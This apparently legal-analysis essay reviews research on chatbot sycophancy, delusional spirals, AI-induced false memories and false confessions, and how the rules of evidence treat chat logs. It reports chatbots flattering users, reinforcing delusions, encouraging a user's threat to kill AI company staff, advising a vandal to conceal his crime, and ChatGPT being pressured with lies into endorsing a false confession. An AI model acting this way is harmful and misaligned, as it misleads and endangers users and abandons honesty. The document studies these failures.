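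In the live-chat experiment, participants recalled a real conflict and discussed it with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers instructed the model to treat the participant's actions as either "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable." The agreeable version endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial chatbots did at the time. Afterwards, participants rated on a seven-point scale how much they had been in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship. The table shows the average ratings from the agreeable version minus those from the critical version.

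| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, different tones | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, different stated sources | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Neither the tone of the reply nor its stated source significantly affected these ratings. Participants trusted the reply less when they thought an AI had written it, but it influenced them about as much. A user's awareness that he was talking to a machine is therefore weak evidence that the machine didn't affect him.

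The effects were smaller when people discussed their own conflicts, perhaps because they already had opinions about them. Even so, people's minds were relatively easy to change about these conflicts. The researchers chose ambiguous, low-stakes situations, such as excluding someone or making someone uncomfortable, and screened out 881 of 1,713 recruits, who either hadn't experienced anything very similar or couldn't recall it. Eight rounds of chat might have less effect on someone's view of a long-standing conflict, such as a twenty-year resentment of a brother.

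Cheng and colleagues describe the second rating as a measure of intentions. It averages participants' agreement with three statements: that they should apologize, that they should do something to make the situation better, and that they should change something about themselves. A person can agree that he should apologize without intending to, so these answers don't amount to intent in the legal sense. They also don't show what participants did, because the researchers didn't check whether anyone later apologized.

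The letters participants wrote to the other person are slightly closer to behavior. Of those who received critical replies, 75 percent apologized or admitted fault in the letter, compared with 50 percent of those who received agreeable replies. But participants wrote the letters for a survey, and the researchers had not planned this analysis in advance.

The experiments had no neutral condition, which is a more serious problem for anyone reading a chat log. The 1.04-point difference in the live chats is between people whose chatbot backed them and people whose chatbot condemned them, so condemnation may have lowered people's opinion of their own behavior more than agreement raised it. Cheng and colleagues tried neutral replies but found that people often read them as approval. They also took the ratings after the conversation, so the results don't show what any individual thought beforehand.

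The experiments are good evidence that a chatbot's stance can affect what people believe about their own behavior. They don't show that an agreeable chatbot made a particular user feel justified, since he may have felt that way already. A reader can check the log to see whether the chatbot ever presented the other person's side. Cheng and colleagues found that agreeable replies did this significantly less often, which might explain part of the replies' effect.

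### Users who discount the flattery

Some users don't treat a chatbot's agreement as evidence. For *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT and read a selection closely. One user reported testing the chatbot by proposing bad business ideas, and it endorsed all of them. Others pretended to be someone else, or put the same question to another company's chatbot. Some wrote prompts to get more critical answers.

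People who discuss chatbot flattery on Reddit probably notice it more than most, and noticing it may not be enough to resist it. But if a user has typed "stop telling me what I want to hear," his later confidence is harder to blame on the chatbot's praise. The absence of such a message doesn't show that a user believed the praise, because a user who silently discounts it can leave the same log as one who believes every word.

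### Delusional spirals

The experiments lasted minutes, while some people talk to a chatbot for hours a day over several months. In a delusional spiral, such a user becomes more and more absorbed in a false belief as the chatbot affirms and extends it. The Stanford-led study of 19 users' logs by Moore and colleagues is the closest look so far at these exchanges.

The researchers recruited some participants through a public survey and others through the Human Line Project, a nonprofit for people who report emotional harm from AI. Their logs contain 4,761 conversations, and one participant supplied almost a third of the messages. Of the chats where the researchers could identify the chatbot, 81 percent were with GPT-4o, so the results may not apply to newer models. All 19 remaining logs showed signs of delusion because the researchers had excluded logs that didn't.

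Moore and colleagues read samples from the logs and drew up 28 codes for labeling messages. Some apply to the chatbot's messages, such as praising the user, claiming to be sentient or discouraging violence. Others apply to the user's, such as expressing isolation, romantic interest or suicidal thoughts. The codes fall into five groups: sycophancy, relationships, delusional content, mental health, and harm to oneself or others.

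There were too many messages to label by hand, so the researchers used Google's Gemini 3 Flash. For each code, the model read a message and the three before it, then scored how well the message matched the code from 0 to 10. The researchers counted a score of at least 7 as a match for most codes, but required at least 9 for the rest, including those about harm.

They then checked 560 messages themselves, with three people judging each one. Gemini agreed with the human majority 78 percent of the time, but it applied labels too freely. The majority confirmed only 183 of its 299 labels. Its reliability varied widely by code. The majority confirmed 15 of 18 labels for praise or encouragement, but only 4 of 13 for attributing "grand significance" to the user or his ideas.

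These errors affect the study's best-known figure, the share of chatbot messages with markers of sycophancy. The paper reports it as more than 80 percent in one place and "more than 70%" in another, and a later summary by Moore and colleagues uses the lower figure. The markers cover much more than agreement with false beliefs. They include praise and encouragement, which appeared in about 65 percent of chatbot messages, and summaries of what the user had just said, which appeared in about 36 percent and can be accurate. The label for endorsing a delusion, which is closer to what most people would worry about, appeared on about 29 percent of chatbot messages and 15 percent of user messages.

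The study also had no comparison group of heavy users who stayed well, so it can't show that these chatbots were more sycophantic than usual, or that the sycophancy caused the delusions. People who were already becoming ill may have talked to chatbots more and drawn more affirmation from them.

The case summaries are more useful for seeing how beliefs developed. One user came to believe they had invented a way of seeing into the future after the chatbot explained some physics wrongly. When the user decided to tell space agencies, the chatbot responded with flattery. The chatbot supplied the false premise, and the belief seems to have formed during the conversations.

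Another user went to the chatbot with articles and accounts from acquaintances that cast doubt on AI sentience. The chatbot dismissed this material and persuaded the user that they had uncovered something dangerous. A log that shows someone raising doubts and then giving them up is fairly strong evidence that the conversation changed what they believed. If the belief is already fully formed when the log opens, that suggests the conversation did not change it.

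A belief's origin is harder to find when the belief grows out of fiction. One participant writing a screenplay had the chatbot play a recurring character. After the chatbot wrote love letters, the participant developed romantic feelings for it. The participant had invented the character and asked for the role-play, but that doesn't mean the attachment existed when the screenplay began. Someone who introduces an idea as fiction may come to believe it only later, and there may be no single message where the change happens.

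### Which side kept the delusion going

In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) used almost the same set of logs to study whether the chatbots only echoed their users or also influenced them. They labeled each message by whether it endorsed a delusion, then tested how well earlier messages predicted later ones.

In simplified form, their equation for the user's messages is

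log-odds of a delusional message = α + β₁z₁ + β₂z₂

Here α is the user's baseline, z₁ is a running total of the chatbot's earlier delusional messages, and z₂ is a running total of the user's own. Each delusional message adds to one of these totals, and its contribution fades as the conversation continues. The β values measure how strongly each total affects the user's next message. A matching equation predicts the chatbot's messages.

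Taking z₁ out of the equation made the predictions much worse. The test statistic was 2,988, and a value above about 16 would have been very unlikely to arise by chance. If the chatbots only echoed their users, removing z₁ should have barely mattered.

A user's delusional message had a strong immediate effect on the chatbot, but half of it faded in less than half a turn. The chatbot's effect on the user was weaker at first but lasted longer, and was the larger of the two after about two turns. Averaged over the logs, the chatbot's earlier delusional messages increased the odds of a delusional message from the user by a little under half, and the user's own earlier delusional messages increased them by almost exactly as much.

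The largest effect was that of the chatbot's messages on its own later ones. Endorsing a delusion roughly tripled the odds that the chatbot would do so again, and it tended to stay with a false idea once it had accepted it. An idea can therefore fill a long stretch of transcript after the user has stopped actively promoting it, and counting how often it appears would exaggerate the user's commitment.

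Mehta and colleagues are clear that this predictive relationship doesn't prove cause. If a user and a chatbot spend an evening on a theory of time travel, each side's messages will help predict the other's simply because they are discussing the same subject. A user's illness might also be getting worse for reasons unrelated to the chatbot. The researchers couldn't test for cause with an experiment, because it would be unethical to try to induce delusions in people.

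For about a third of the user messages that the software labeled as delusional, most of the human judges used to check it disagreed with the label. Even a correct label describes what the message says, which may differ from what the user believes. Someone who types "yes, the portal is open" might be convinced of it or might be playing along.

A lawyer in a single legal case probably can't safely argue either that the chatbot only reflected the user's ideas or that the chatbot was to blame. There is evidence that chatbots also influence users, but users' messages had the stronger immediate effect.

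### Replies to talk of suicide and violence

Moore and colleagues looked separately at messages in which users expressed thoughts of harming themselves or others. Two of the researchers read every message Gemini had flagged, and confirmed 69 of the 81 flagged for suicide or self-harm and 82 of the 133 flagged for violence. More than a third of the messages flagged for violence were therefore false alarms, which is a good reason for investigators not to rely on automated searches of a suspect's chats.

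After users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot acknowledged their painful feelings in 66 percent of cases and discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56 percent. It encouraged or assisted self-harm in about 10 percent. The researchers counted any of these responses that appeared in the next three messages, and the categories can overlap.

The figures for violence are less certain. According to the paper's introduction and later summary, the chatbot encouraged users' violent thoughts in a third of cases and discouraged them in about 17 percent. Another passage puts encouragement at 17 percent, which looks like a mix-up of the two numbers. The software was also poor at recognizing encouragement. Human reviewers who checked a sample confirmed only 3 of 10 messages that it had labeled as assisting violence. Only two of the 19 participants sent five or more violent messages,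 so the percentages reflect very few people.

One user believed that an AI company had killed his AI girlfriend, and wrote of its staff, "I will find a way to kill them." The chatbot suggested that he try to resurrect her first, and told him to take revenge "with her beside you" if he still wanted it after that.

The belief and the threat may have different origins. Moore and colleagues think the participants' conversations about conscious chatbots being erased fed their delusions about AI developers, so the chatbot may well have helped create his belief that someone had killed her. But in this exchange he proposed killing people, and the chatbot then encouraged him.

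Moore and colleagues also quote a message that reads, "She told me to kill them I will try. In a while." The writer attributes the idea to someone else, so a court would want to know who "she" was and find the earlier message, if there was one. It would also have to decide whether "I will try" expressed a real purpose. None of these studies measured whether people intended to act. Cheng and colleagues asked people about apologies, Batista and Griffiths asked about number rules, and Moore and colleagues labeled what users wrote without testing whether they meant to carry it out.

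## What leading questions and false confessions teach

Psychologists have long studied how a questioner, usually a police officer, can shape what eyewitnesses and crime suspects say. Chat logs raise a similar problem, because the user's later messages may repeat what the chatbot supplied. But nobody detains or accuses a chatbot user, so only some of this research applies.

### One verb in a question

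In *Reconstruction of Automobile Destruction* (1974), Loftus and Palmer showed 45 students films of car crashes and asked how fast the cars had been going. Only the verb in the question varied. Students asked about cars that "smashed" into each other estimated an average of 40.8 miles per hour, while those asked about cars that "contacted" each other estimated 31.8. The averages for "collided," "bumped" and "hit" fell in between.

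An unsure student might have taken the verb as a hint without remembering the crash any differently. So in a second experiment, Loftus and Palmer showed 150 students a film of a crash and split them into three groups of 50. They asked one group the speed question with "smashed," asked another with "hit," and did not ask the third about speed. A week later, without seeing the film again, the students said whether they had seen any broken glass. The film showed none, but 16 students in the "smashed" group said yes, compared with 7 in the "hit" group and 6 in the group that had no speed question.

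Six people reported imaginary glass without any leading verb, so "smashed" probably accounts for about ten of the 16 errors, but nobody can tell which ten. A lawyer who cites this kind of research on behalf of one chatbot user has the same difficulty showing that leading wording affected that particular user.

Psychologists call this the misinformation effect. Wiechert, Verschueren and colleagues, in *The misinformation effect*, describe it as robust but say its mechanisms remain debated. The question might change the memory, or the person might have no memory either way and simply trust the questioner. In the second case, a "yes" is closer to acquiescence than to a new belief.

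It is harder to plant a false memory of a whole event than of a detail. In Loftus's "Lost in the Mall" experiment, researchers suggested to people that they had been lost in a shopping mall as children. Murphy and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and found that 35 percent of participants reported a false memory. But a later reanalysis of the same data found that none of them had formed a fully false memory (summarized in Neuroscience News, *False Memories Are Harder to Create Than Once Thought*). Many had described something that really happened to them, or had doubted the fake details. By analogy, it is more plausible that a chatbot led a user to misremember one detail of a quarrel than that it led him to remember a quarrel that never happened.

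### Suggestible people and compliant people

Some people resist leading questions better than others. In the 1980s the psychologist Gisli Gudjonsson designed two tests of this, the Gudjonsson Suggestibility Scales. An examiner asks misleading questions, and a score called yield measures how far the person accepts them. The examiner then criticizes the answers, and a score called shift measures how far the person changes them. A separate questionnaire measures compliance, the tendency to go along with requests to gain something. *Police-Induced Confessions, 2.0* (Kassin, Cleary and colleagues, 2025), a scientific review that Gudjonsson helped write, reports that yield is largely related to cognitive factors, while shift has more to do with anxiety and self-esteem.

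A suggestible person comes to accept what the questioner implies, while a compliant person goes along with it but may privately reject it. Suppose a chatbot writes to the tenant whose landlord kept her deposit, "It sounds like you've wanted to get back at him for months," and she answers "yeah." She may now believe it, or she may just be agreeing to get to the advice about her deposit.

Gudjonsson examined 34 British wrongful convictions that rested mainly on confessions. The suspect's mental vulnerabilities were the main issue in 24 of them, and in 19 of those the most important vulnerability was high suggestibility, high compliance or both.

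A meta-analysis by Otgaar and colleagues (2021) found that suggestibility and compliance were strongly linked to possible false confessions in field studies. The effect was 1.09 standard deviations for suggestibility and 1.28 for compliance. In laboratory experiments, it was 0.33 for suggestibility and not statistically significant for compliance. Field researchers often can't be sure that a disputed confession was false, and experimenters can't apply much pressure. Chatbot users are also under little pressure, so the smaller laboratory figure is probably the better guide.

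A defendant's test score could still be relevant to his chat log. But the scales measure how he answers a human examiner in a formal interview, so the score is only indirect evidence of how he responds to a chatbot at home.

### The forbidden key

Kassin and Kiechel (1996), in *The Social Psychology of False Confessions*, gave students a reaction-time task on a computer and told them not to press a certain key. The experimenters then accused each student of damaging the computer by pressing that key. All the students were innocent, and all denied it at first. In some sessions, a confederate (someone secretly working with the experimenters) said she had seen the student hit the key. The experimenters then asked each student to sign a confession.

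Forty-eight percent of students signed a confession when there was no false witness, and 94 percent signed when there was one. Compared with students who worked slowly and faced no false witness, those who worked fast and faced one were more likely to sign, to believe they had done it, and to "remember" details of how it happened.

The 48 percent of students who signed after a bare accusation matter as much as the 94 percent. They probably signed because anyone can hit a wrong key without noticing and the consequences seemed small. People are much less likely to be unsure whether they stabbed someone, but they are often unsure of their own motives. If a chatbot tells the bookkeeper that she moved her employer's money out of resentment, she may remember nothing that contradicts it. The experiment didn't test beliefs about motives, so this is only a plausible extension.

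Later experiments strengthened the result. Horselenberg and colleagues (2006) found the effect even when confessing would cost participants money. Nash and Wade (2009) showed participants doctored video of themselves "stealing" from the bank in a gambling game. All of them confessed, and most came to believe they had stolen the money. In a meta-analysis cited by Kassin and colleagues, Catlin and colleagues (2023) found that false evidence multiplied the odds of a false confession by 2.88 compared with direct questioning.

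### Three types of false confession

False confessions contributed to nearly 30 percent of the cases in which DNA testing has cleared convicted people in the United States. Psychologists divide such confessions into three types, a scheme Kassin and Wrightsman proposed in 1985.

People make voluntary false confessions without any pressure from police. About 200 people confessed to the 1932 kidnapping of the aviator Charles Lindbergh's baby. Some false confessors want notoriety or can't tell fact from fantasy, many are protecting someone, and one man confessed to a murder to impress his girlfriend.

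In a compliant false confession, the suspect knows he is innocent but gives in to escape the interrogation or to gain something. Five teenagers confessed in this way to the attack on a jogger in New York's Central Park in 1989. They immediately took their confessions back, but juries convicted them, and it took 13 years to clear their names.

In an internalized false confession, the suspect comes to believe he may be guilty. In 1973, 18-year-old Peter Reilly found his mother beaten to death. Police told him he had failed an infallible lie-detector test. After hours of questioning he said, "Well, it really looks like I did it," and he later described slashing her throat with a razor.

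Voluntary false confessions are the most relevant type for chat logs. Nobody forced those 200 people to confess to the Lindbergh kidnapping. A prosecutor can fairly point out that nobody forced a user to type "I've hurt people before," and this makes some explanations for a false statement unlikely, but the user may still have been boasting, fantasizing or trying to protect someone.

People tend to believe confessions partly because they assume that nobody would invent a statement against their own interest. That assumption is weaker for a chat, because a user who thinks that no one else will read it has little reason to expect that his words will hurt him. He may be more candid than he would be with police, but also freer to make things up.

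### How a false account comes to look well informed

Police learn to hold back certain facts about a crime and see whether the suspect volunteers them, because an innocent person should know only what is public. The test fails if an interrogator reveals one of these facts and the suspect repeats it, a problem called contamination.

In *The Substance of False Confessions*, Garrett (2010) studied 40 people who had confessed to rapes or murders and whom DNA tests later cleared. He obtained trial or pretrial records for 38 of them. Police said 36 of the 38 had given specific details of the crime. In 27 cases, detectives stressed that those details were secret or matched other evidence.

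Jeffrey Deskovic, one of the 40, was a teenager when police in New York State questioned him about a classmate's murder. They said he drew an accurate diagram of three crime scenes that they had never made public, and told them he hit the victim with a Gatorade bottle. They also said a search the next day turned up a Gatorade bottle cap. The district attorney told jurors that detectives had disclosed nothing to him. DNA tests before the trial had excluded Deskovic, but the jury convicted him. He spent more than 15 years in prison before new tests pointed to another man, who confessed. Police had turned their tape recorder on and off, leaving only 35 minutes of recordings from hours of questioning, so nobody can trace how Deskovic learned each detail.

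*Contaminated Confessions Revisited* (Garrett, 2015) added 26 newer cases, and the proportion of false confessions containing supposed inside information barely changed, at 62 of 66. Only one of the 66 people, Johnny Williams, seems to have had his whole interrogation recorded, and he could say almost nothing about the crime beyond "I guess I did it." One case proves little, but this is what one would expect if police usually supplied the details in the other confessions.

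A confession can also change as the police theory changes. After DNA tests excluded Jamie Lee Peterson, a suspect in a Michigan murder, he changed his story and confessed to committing it with another man. His lawyer told the jury that nobody had discussed a second attacker until the test results came in.

Detectives can give a suspect details of the crime without being dishonest. They may ask leading questions, show him photographs of the scene, or mention facts they assume he already knows. In an interview quoted in the Innocence Project's *Research Focuses on False Confessions*, Garrett also suggests that police may have "lost track of what happened" during a complicated interrogation. Alceste, Jones and Kassin (2020) point out that without a recording, an innocent person would struggle to prove that the information came from the investigator.

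Garrett's cases can't show how often people confess falsely, because he studied only people whom DNA had cleared. Contamination doesn't prove innocence. Guilty and innocent suspects can both repeat a fact that a detective has told them, so the fact no longer helps to tell them apart.

The same thing can happen in a chat. Suppose the bookkeeper asks how thefts at small companies go unnoticed, and the chatbot mentions that some employees keep each transfer below the amount that needs a second signature. Thirty turns later she writes, "I'd stay under the signature limit." Quoted alone, the message makes her look as if she had studied the company's controls, but she probably got the idea from the chatbot's earlier reply. Her words may still matter, because "I'd" could be a step toward adopting the method, but her knowledge of it is not a sign of earlier planning.

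### A chatbot as the interviewer

*Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024), by Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues including Loftus, reports an experiment on leading questions and chatbots. The researchers showed 200 people a silent, two-and-a-half-minute security video of an armed robbery and assigned 50 to each of four conditions. The first group had no interview. The second answered 25 yes-or-no questions in a written survey, the third got the same questions from a scripted chatbot, and the fourth got them from a chatbot running GPT-4, which also commented on each answer.

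Five of the questions contained a false detail. One asked whether there was a security camera "where the robbers dropped off the car," although the robbers had arrived on foot. If a participant said yes, the GPT-4 chatbot might confirm the camera and add that it had probably filmed the car and the robbers' faces. Afterwards, all participants answered questions about what they had seen, some of which tested whether they believed the five false details. They answered them again a week later. The table shows how often they accepted those details.

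| Condition | Same day | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| No interview | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Written survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| GPT-4 chatbot with feedback | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The 36.4 percent is a share of answers, though the paper sometimes describes it as a share of users. On average, participants in that group accepted 1.82 of the five false details, compared with 0.54 in the group with no interview. The scripted chatbot's group accepted 1.34, so the leading questions account for more of the increase than GPT-4's feedback does.

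Chan and colleagues emphasize that the false memories from the GPT-4 chatbot persisted for a week. Over that week, however, the gap in false memories between the chatbot group and the group with no interview shrank from about 26 percentage points to 16, because the group with no interview made more errors the second time. The first round of follow-up questions had mentioned the false details, which may have caused some of those errors.

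Confidence in false memories was about twice as high after the GPT-4 chatbot as after no interview, but part of that difference reflects how many people had a false memory. The no-interview group's average was below the lowest score possible for someone with a false memory, so that average must include people who had none and scored zero.

One exchange shows how the feedback could sway someone who was right. A participant doubted that any robber had a tattoo, and none did. The chatbot replied that this "does not coincide with the records we have" and suggested that a tattoo would have been easy to miss. The participant later reported having seen one.

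A defense lawyer should be careful with this study because the researchers told participants they were talking to a police chatbot and instructed the model to confirm the false details. The study tested memories of a video, and no participant described their own intentions. It is early evidence that fluent confirmation can strengthen an error, but its rates don't apply to someone asking ordinary ChatGPT for advice.

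A follow-up study by an overlapping team found a similar effect. In *Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025), 180 people read an article. Some then read an honest or misleading summary of it, others discussed it with an honest or misleading chatbot, and the rest did neither. According to PsyPost, the misleading chatbot created the most false memories, while the effect of the misleading summary was small enough to be chance. People who had talked to the misleading chatbot were also the least confident in their memories. This suggests that a conversation can distort memory more than written text can, but here too the researchers had set the chatbot up to mislead.

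### When the chatbot confesses

In 2026, Paul Heaton, a criminologist at the University of Pennsylvania's law school, spent a weekend trying to make ChatGPT confess to a crime, as he told The Intercept (2026). He accused it of hacking his email and texting his contacts, which it could not have done, and used the Reid technique, a confrontational method that many American police departments teach. He told it that things would go better if it admitted what it had done, but this failed. *A Chatbot's False Confession* (Knox, 2026) quotes one of its replies: "I won't produce a false confession."

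Heaton then lied, naming a real OpenAI employee and claiming that this person had found a flaw in the code that made the hacking possible. He also offered to draft the confession himself, and eventually arrived at wording that ChatGPT would endorse. The final text attributes the finding to an investigation by OpenAI and continues, "I accept this conclusion." ChatGPT therefore accepted what Heaton said someone else had found, without ever describing hacking anything.

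The model gave in here, not the user. Saul Kassin, the psychologist behind much of the research on false confessions, told The Intercept that ChatGPT doesn't suffer from stress or fatigue, and asked who isn't vulnerable if even a chatbot can be made to confess. That inference is weak because a suspect can check a detective's lie against his own memory of the evening, and ChatGPT had no such memory to consult. Language models also give a lot of weight to outside sources that seem credible, as the experiments on in-context updating showed. *When Agents "Misremember" Collectively* (2026) tested 13 models and found that social pressure could produce false "memories" in all of them.

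Heaton's own messages are more useful for interpreting chat logs. He repeatedly accused ChatGPT, in detail, of breaking into his email, which he knew had not happened. Someone who found the log without the explanation might conclude that he believed the accusation.

### Pressure and reward

Compliant false confessions usually follow long interrogations. American investigators estimate that an ordinary session lasts 1.6 hours. Drizin and Leo (2004) found an average of 16.3 hours across 47 proven false confessions with a recorded interrogation length. *Coercion, Trauma, and Grief in the Interrogation Room* (Drizin, Leo and colleagues, 2026), a study of 22 people who falsely confessed to killing a family member, lists lengthy custody and sleep deprivation among the risk factors. Amanda Knox says Italian police questioned her about her roommate's murder in 2007 for 53 hours over five days, in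 a language she barely spoke and with no lawyer.

Research on suspects who confess to end an interrogation doesn't apply to chatbot users, who can close the app. Fatigue may be an exception. In one version of the forbidden-key experiment, in which participants are falsely accused of pressing a key they were told not to touch, those who had stayed awake all night were more likely to sign a confession the next morning. A user typing at 5 a.m. may be just as tired, even though nobody is keeping him awake.

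A suspect may agree with a detective to end the conversation, while a user may agree with a chatbot to keep it going. The chatbot is always available, rarely sounds impatient, and often rewards an answer with praise and another suggestion. A lonely user might play along with a revenge plot for hours because he enjoys the company. His persistence would then be good evidence that he liked the conversation, but weaker evidence that he wanted revenge. Scales built to measure resistance to an unpleasant examiner may not detect this kind of compliance.

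Repetition could matter too. Chan and colleagues cite earlier work in which repeated suggestions made people more likely to remember things they had never witnessed. Their participants talked to the chatbot for only 10 to 20 minutes, but some users return to the same subject for months.

Interrogators also use sympathy, and psychologists disagree with the firm that teaches the Reid technique about whether this causes false confessions. A detective may suggest that the victim provoked the crime or that anyone would have done the same, a tactic known as minimization. In *Research Scientist Gets It Wrong*, Buckley (2024) replies to critics on the firm's behalf and blames false confessions on threats, promises of leniency, excessively long questioning and similar misconduct. If he is right, the research has little bearing on chatbots, which do none of these things in an ordinary chat. But Kassin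 and colleagues cite experiments in which minimization alone increased false confessions. In one of them, Russano and colleagues (2005) accused students of cheating, and sympathetic excuses raised the confession rate among guilty students and raised it even more among innocent ones.

The experiments support Kassin and colleagues on this point, and an agreeable chatbot often offers similar excuses. But minimization works on suspects partly because it leads them to expect a lighter punishment. A chatbot has no power over punishment, so the effect is probably weaker. Its sympathy might also prompt a true admission. If it tells the bookkeeper that underpaid employees often help themselves, and she replies that she did, the excuse may only have made it easier for her to admit the truth.

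### Whose theory, and whose details

A detective usually begins an interrogation with a theory that the suspect is guilty and steers the questions toward it. In a chat, the user normally picks the subject, so the opening message is much less open to contamination than anything a suspect says in an interrogation.

The findings on contamination carry over best to chat logs, but they apply differently to past crimes and future plans. A detective knows things about a crime that an innocent suspect doesn't, whereas ChatGPT normally has no information about an unsolved local murder beyond what the user types or what it finds online. Suppose a suspect had told a chatbot, before police found anything, that he had hit the victim with a bottle and left the cap on the path. Unless he could have heard this from a witness or someone else who knew, the message would be far stronger evidence than Deskovic's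 confession, because the chatbot could not have supplied those details.

A chatbot often has more information about how to carry out a plan than the user does, and within seconds it can produce a timetable, a list of supplies and an answer to every objection. The number of details in a chat log is therefore a poor measure of the user's commitment. Detail that would suggest hours of thought in a handwritten plan may show only that the user asked the chatbot one short question.

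Readers may still find the detail convincing. Appleby and colleagues (2013) analyzed 20 false confessions and found that all of them described sights and sounds from the crime and 40 percent included remorse or an apology. In a mock trial, a detailed confession produced more convictions than a bare admission. Chatbots easily write this kind of detail.

Telling jurors where the detail came from may not fully solve the problem. Mindthoff and colleagues (2024) combined 83 samples of mock jurors and found that they gave coerced confessions less weight than voluntary ones, but that even coerced confessions raised the conviction rate. Wallace and Kassin (2012) found a similar effect in judges. They gave 132 experienced judges a case summary, which in some versions included a confession that police had obtained under heavy pressure. Most judges who read that confession recognized it as coerced and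 said that it should not have been admitted, but it still made them substantially more likely to find the defendant guilty.

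## How the rules of evidence treat a chat log

American courts can usually admit a chat log without much difficulty. The Federal Rules of Evidence, which govern federal trials and which most states have largely copied, treat the user's messages differently from the chatbot's replies. A message may also be admissible for one purpose but not another. The rules mostly leave the question of what the user meant to jurors, such as those who saw ChatGPT logs in *United States v. Rinderknecht*, the Palisades Fire prosecution.

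Suppose the tenant whose landlord kept her deposit mails him a letter threatening to report him to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) unless he pays her $1,800. Federal prosecutors charge her with blackmail. Police find a chatbot conversation on her phone. She begins, "My landlord kept my $1,800 deposit, so last week I told him he'd regret it." The chatbot replies that he is probably hiding rental income from the IRS and suggests a letter offering to keep quiet if he pays. She types, "yes, go on." The chatbot drafts the letter but adds that demanding money in return for silence may be a crime. Her last message is, "I only want my money back, I'm not trying to scare anyone." The landlord receives the letter four days later.

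### Showing that the log is genuine

Under Rule 901, prosecutors must first offer enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the log is what they claim it is. This is a low standard. An officer could testify that the phone was in the tenant's pocket and that the account used her email address. Messages that mention the size of her deposit also help, since few other people would know it. Under Rule 902, a forensic examiner can often certify a copy of the phone's data in writing instead of testifying about it.

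The judge doesn't have to be sure that the tenant typed every message. The tenant can tell the jury that her roommate was using the phone that night, but the judge will probably still admit the log. Authentication doesn't show that a log is complete, because a transcript that omits rejected replies can still be a genuine copy of what the app displayed.

The committee that drafts the federal evidence rules is considering a stricter test for AI fabrications. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, by the committee's chair, Judge Furman (2026), describes a working draft of a new Rule 901(c). Under the draft, a party who produced evidence that generative AI had fabricated an item could force the other side to show that the item was more likely than not authentic. The draft covers text as well as video, so a forged conversation could trigger it. A real conversation presumably would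 not, even though generative AI wrote half of it, because nobody would be passing off the AI's half as something else.

The committee isn't yet convinced it needs the rule, partly because only 15 of the 931 federal judges who answered a survey had seen a deepfake challenge. According to *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026), the law professor who drafts for the committee has proposed listing some warning signs of fabrication, including inconsistent timestamps and a copy offered without the original file. A chat screenshot offered without the underlying data would fit the second.

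### The user's own words

Hearsay is a statement made outside the trial and offered to prove that what it asserts is true. Courts generally exclude it because the other side had no chance to cross-examine the speaker. But Rule 801(d)(2)(A) exempts a party's own statement when an opponent offers it. Prosecutors can therefore use the tenant's first message to prove that she told her landlord he would regret keeping the deposit.

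The party offering a user's message against her doesn't have to show that she was sincere or sober, or that she knew the message could hurt her. If she was exaggerating, she can testify to that or have her lawyer argue it. Admitting the message is not a finding that it is true.

This exemption doesn't help the tenant offer her own last message, in which she denied trying to scare anyone. She needs Rule 803(3), which allows statements about a person's state of mind at the time of speaking, including motive, intent or plan. "I only want my money back" describes what she wanted as she typed it. The exception wouldn't cover "I didn't mean to scare him last week," because that is a memory of an earlier state of mind. The admissible message describes her purpose four days before the letter arrived, and she may have changed her mind before mailing it.

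Many messages to chatbots are questions or requests, which usually aren't hearsay because they don't assert anything. For example, a lawyer can offer the question "How do I mail a letter anonymously?" for what it suggests about the person asking.

### An admission and a question

Ryan Schaefer, the Missouri student who damaged 17 cars, first asked ChatGPT "what if" he had smashed up multiple cars, according to the police report quoted by Waldvogel and De Vynck. He soon stopped posing it as a hypothetical. Tech Times UK's *'Don't Admit Anything'* (2026) reports that he began the chat about ten minutes after leaving the scene, continued for an hour, and confessed to breaking the glass on random vehicles.

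Schaefer pleaded guilty, so no jury had to weigh the log. At a trial, prosecutors could have offered his messages as his own statements to prove that he did the damage. This would have required little inference, because he said he had done it. He had been drinking, which might make him unreliable about details, but the damaged cars supported his admission.

The chatbot's half of the log needs more care. The chatbot called the vandalism serious, then offered "damage control" advice to tell nobody, stay away from the scene, and remember that he didn't have to explain himself to the police. A prosecutor who quoted this as Schaefer's plan for hiding the crime would be attributing the chatbot's words to him. His question about whether anyone could know it was him shows that he worried about getting caught. But he later gave police his phone and password, which was not what the chatbot had recommended.

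The Michigan tire salesman's log requires a longer inference. He told ChatGPT that he had deleted an email from his Yahoo account a year earlier, which is an admission about a past act, much like Schaefer's. He then asked whether Yahoo could still retrieve it, and later, "So even with a court ordered subpoena yahoo cannot retrieve the deleted email?" To find a guilty purpose in these questions, a reader has to infer both that he hoped Yahoo could not retrieve the email and that he hoped this because the email would hurt his case.

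Someone trying to recover an email for his own lawyer might ask the first question. The second fits that explanation less well, although ChatGPT's unquoted reply may have mentioned subpoenas before he did. He also asked after the lawsuit had begun, and what he hoped then is weak evidence of why he had deleted the email a year earlier. The judge who found that he had intentionally withheld information had seen much more of the record than these two questions.

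### Whether the model's words need a human speaker

Some lawyers would keep most chat transcripts away from juries. Yannacone argues in *Can a Chatbot be a Witness?* that evidence law requires a declarant, meaning a person who made the statement. Because a language model isn't a person and can't be put under oath or cross-examined, Yannacone concludes that a transcript containing its words "fails the threshold requirement for admission."

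The Rules define hearsay as a statement by a declarant, who must be a person, so the hearsay rule gives no reason to exclude a statement that no person made. Furman similarly calls the rule "likely to be inapplicable" to AI output in general, because the rule's remedy is cross-examination. In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), a federal appeals court held that a map pin that Google Earth had placed automatically was not hearsay, since the program had made the assertion. Courts also admit photographs and thermometer readings, which have no declarant either.

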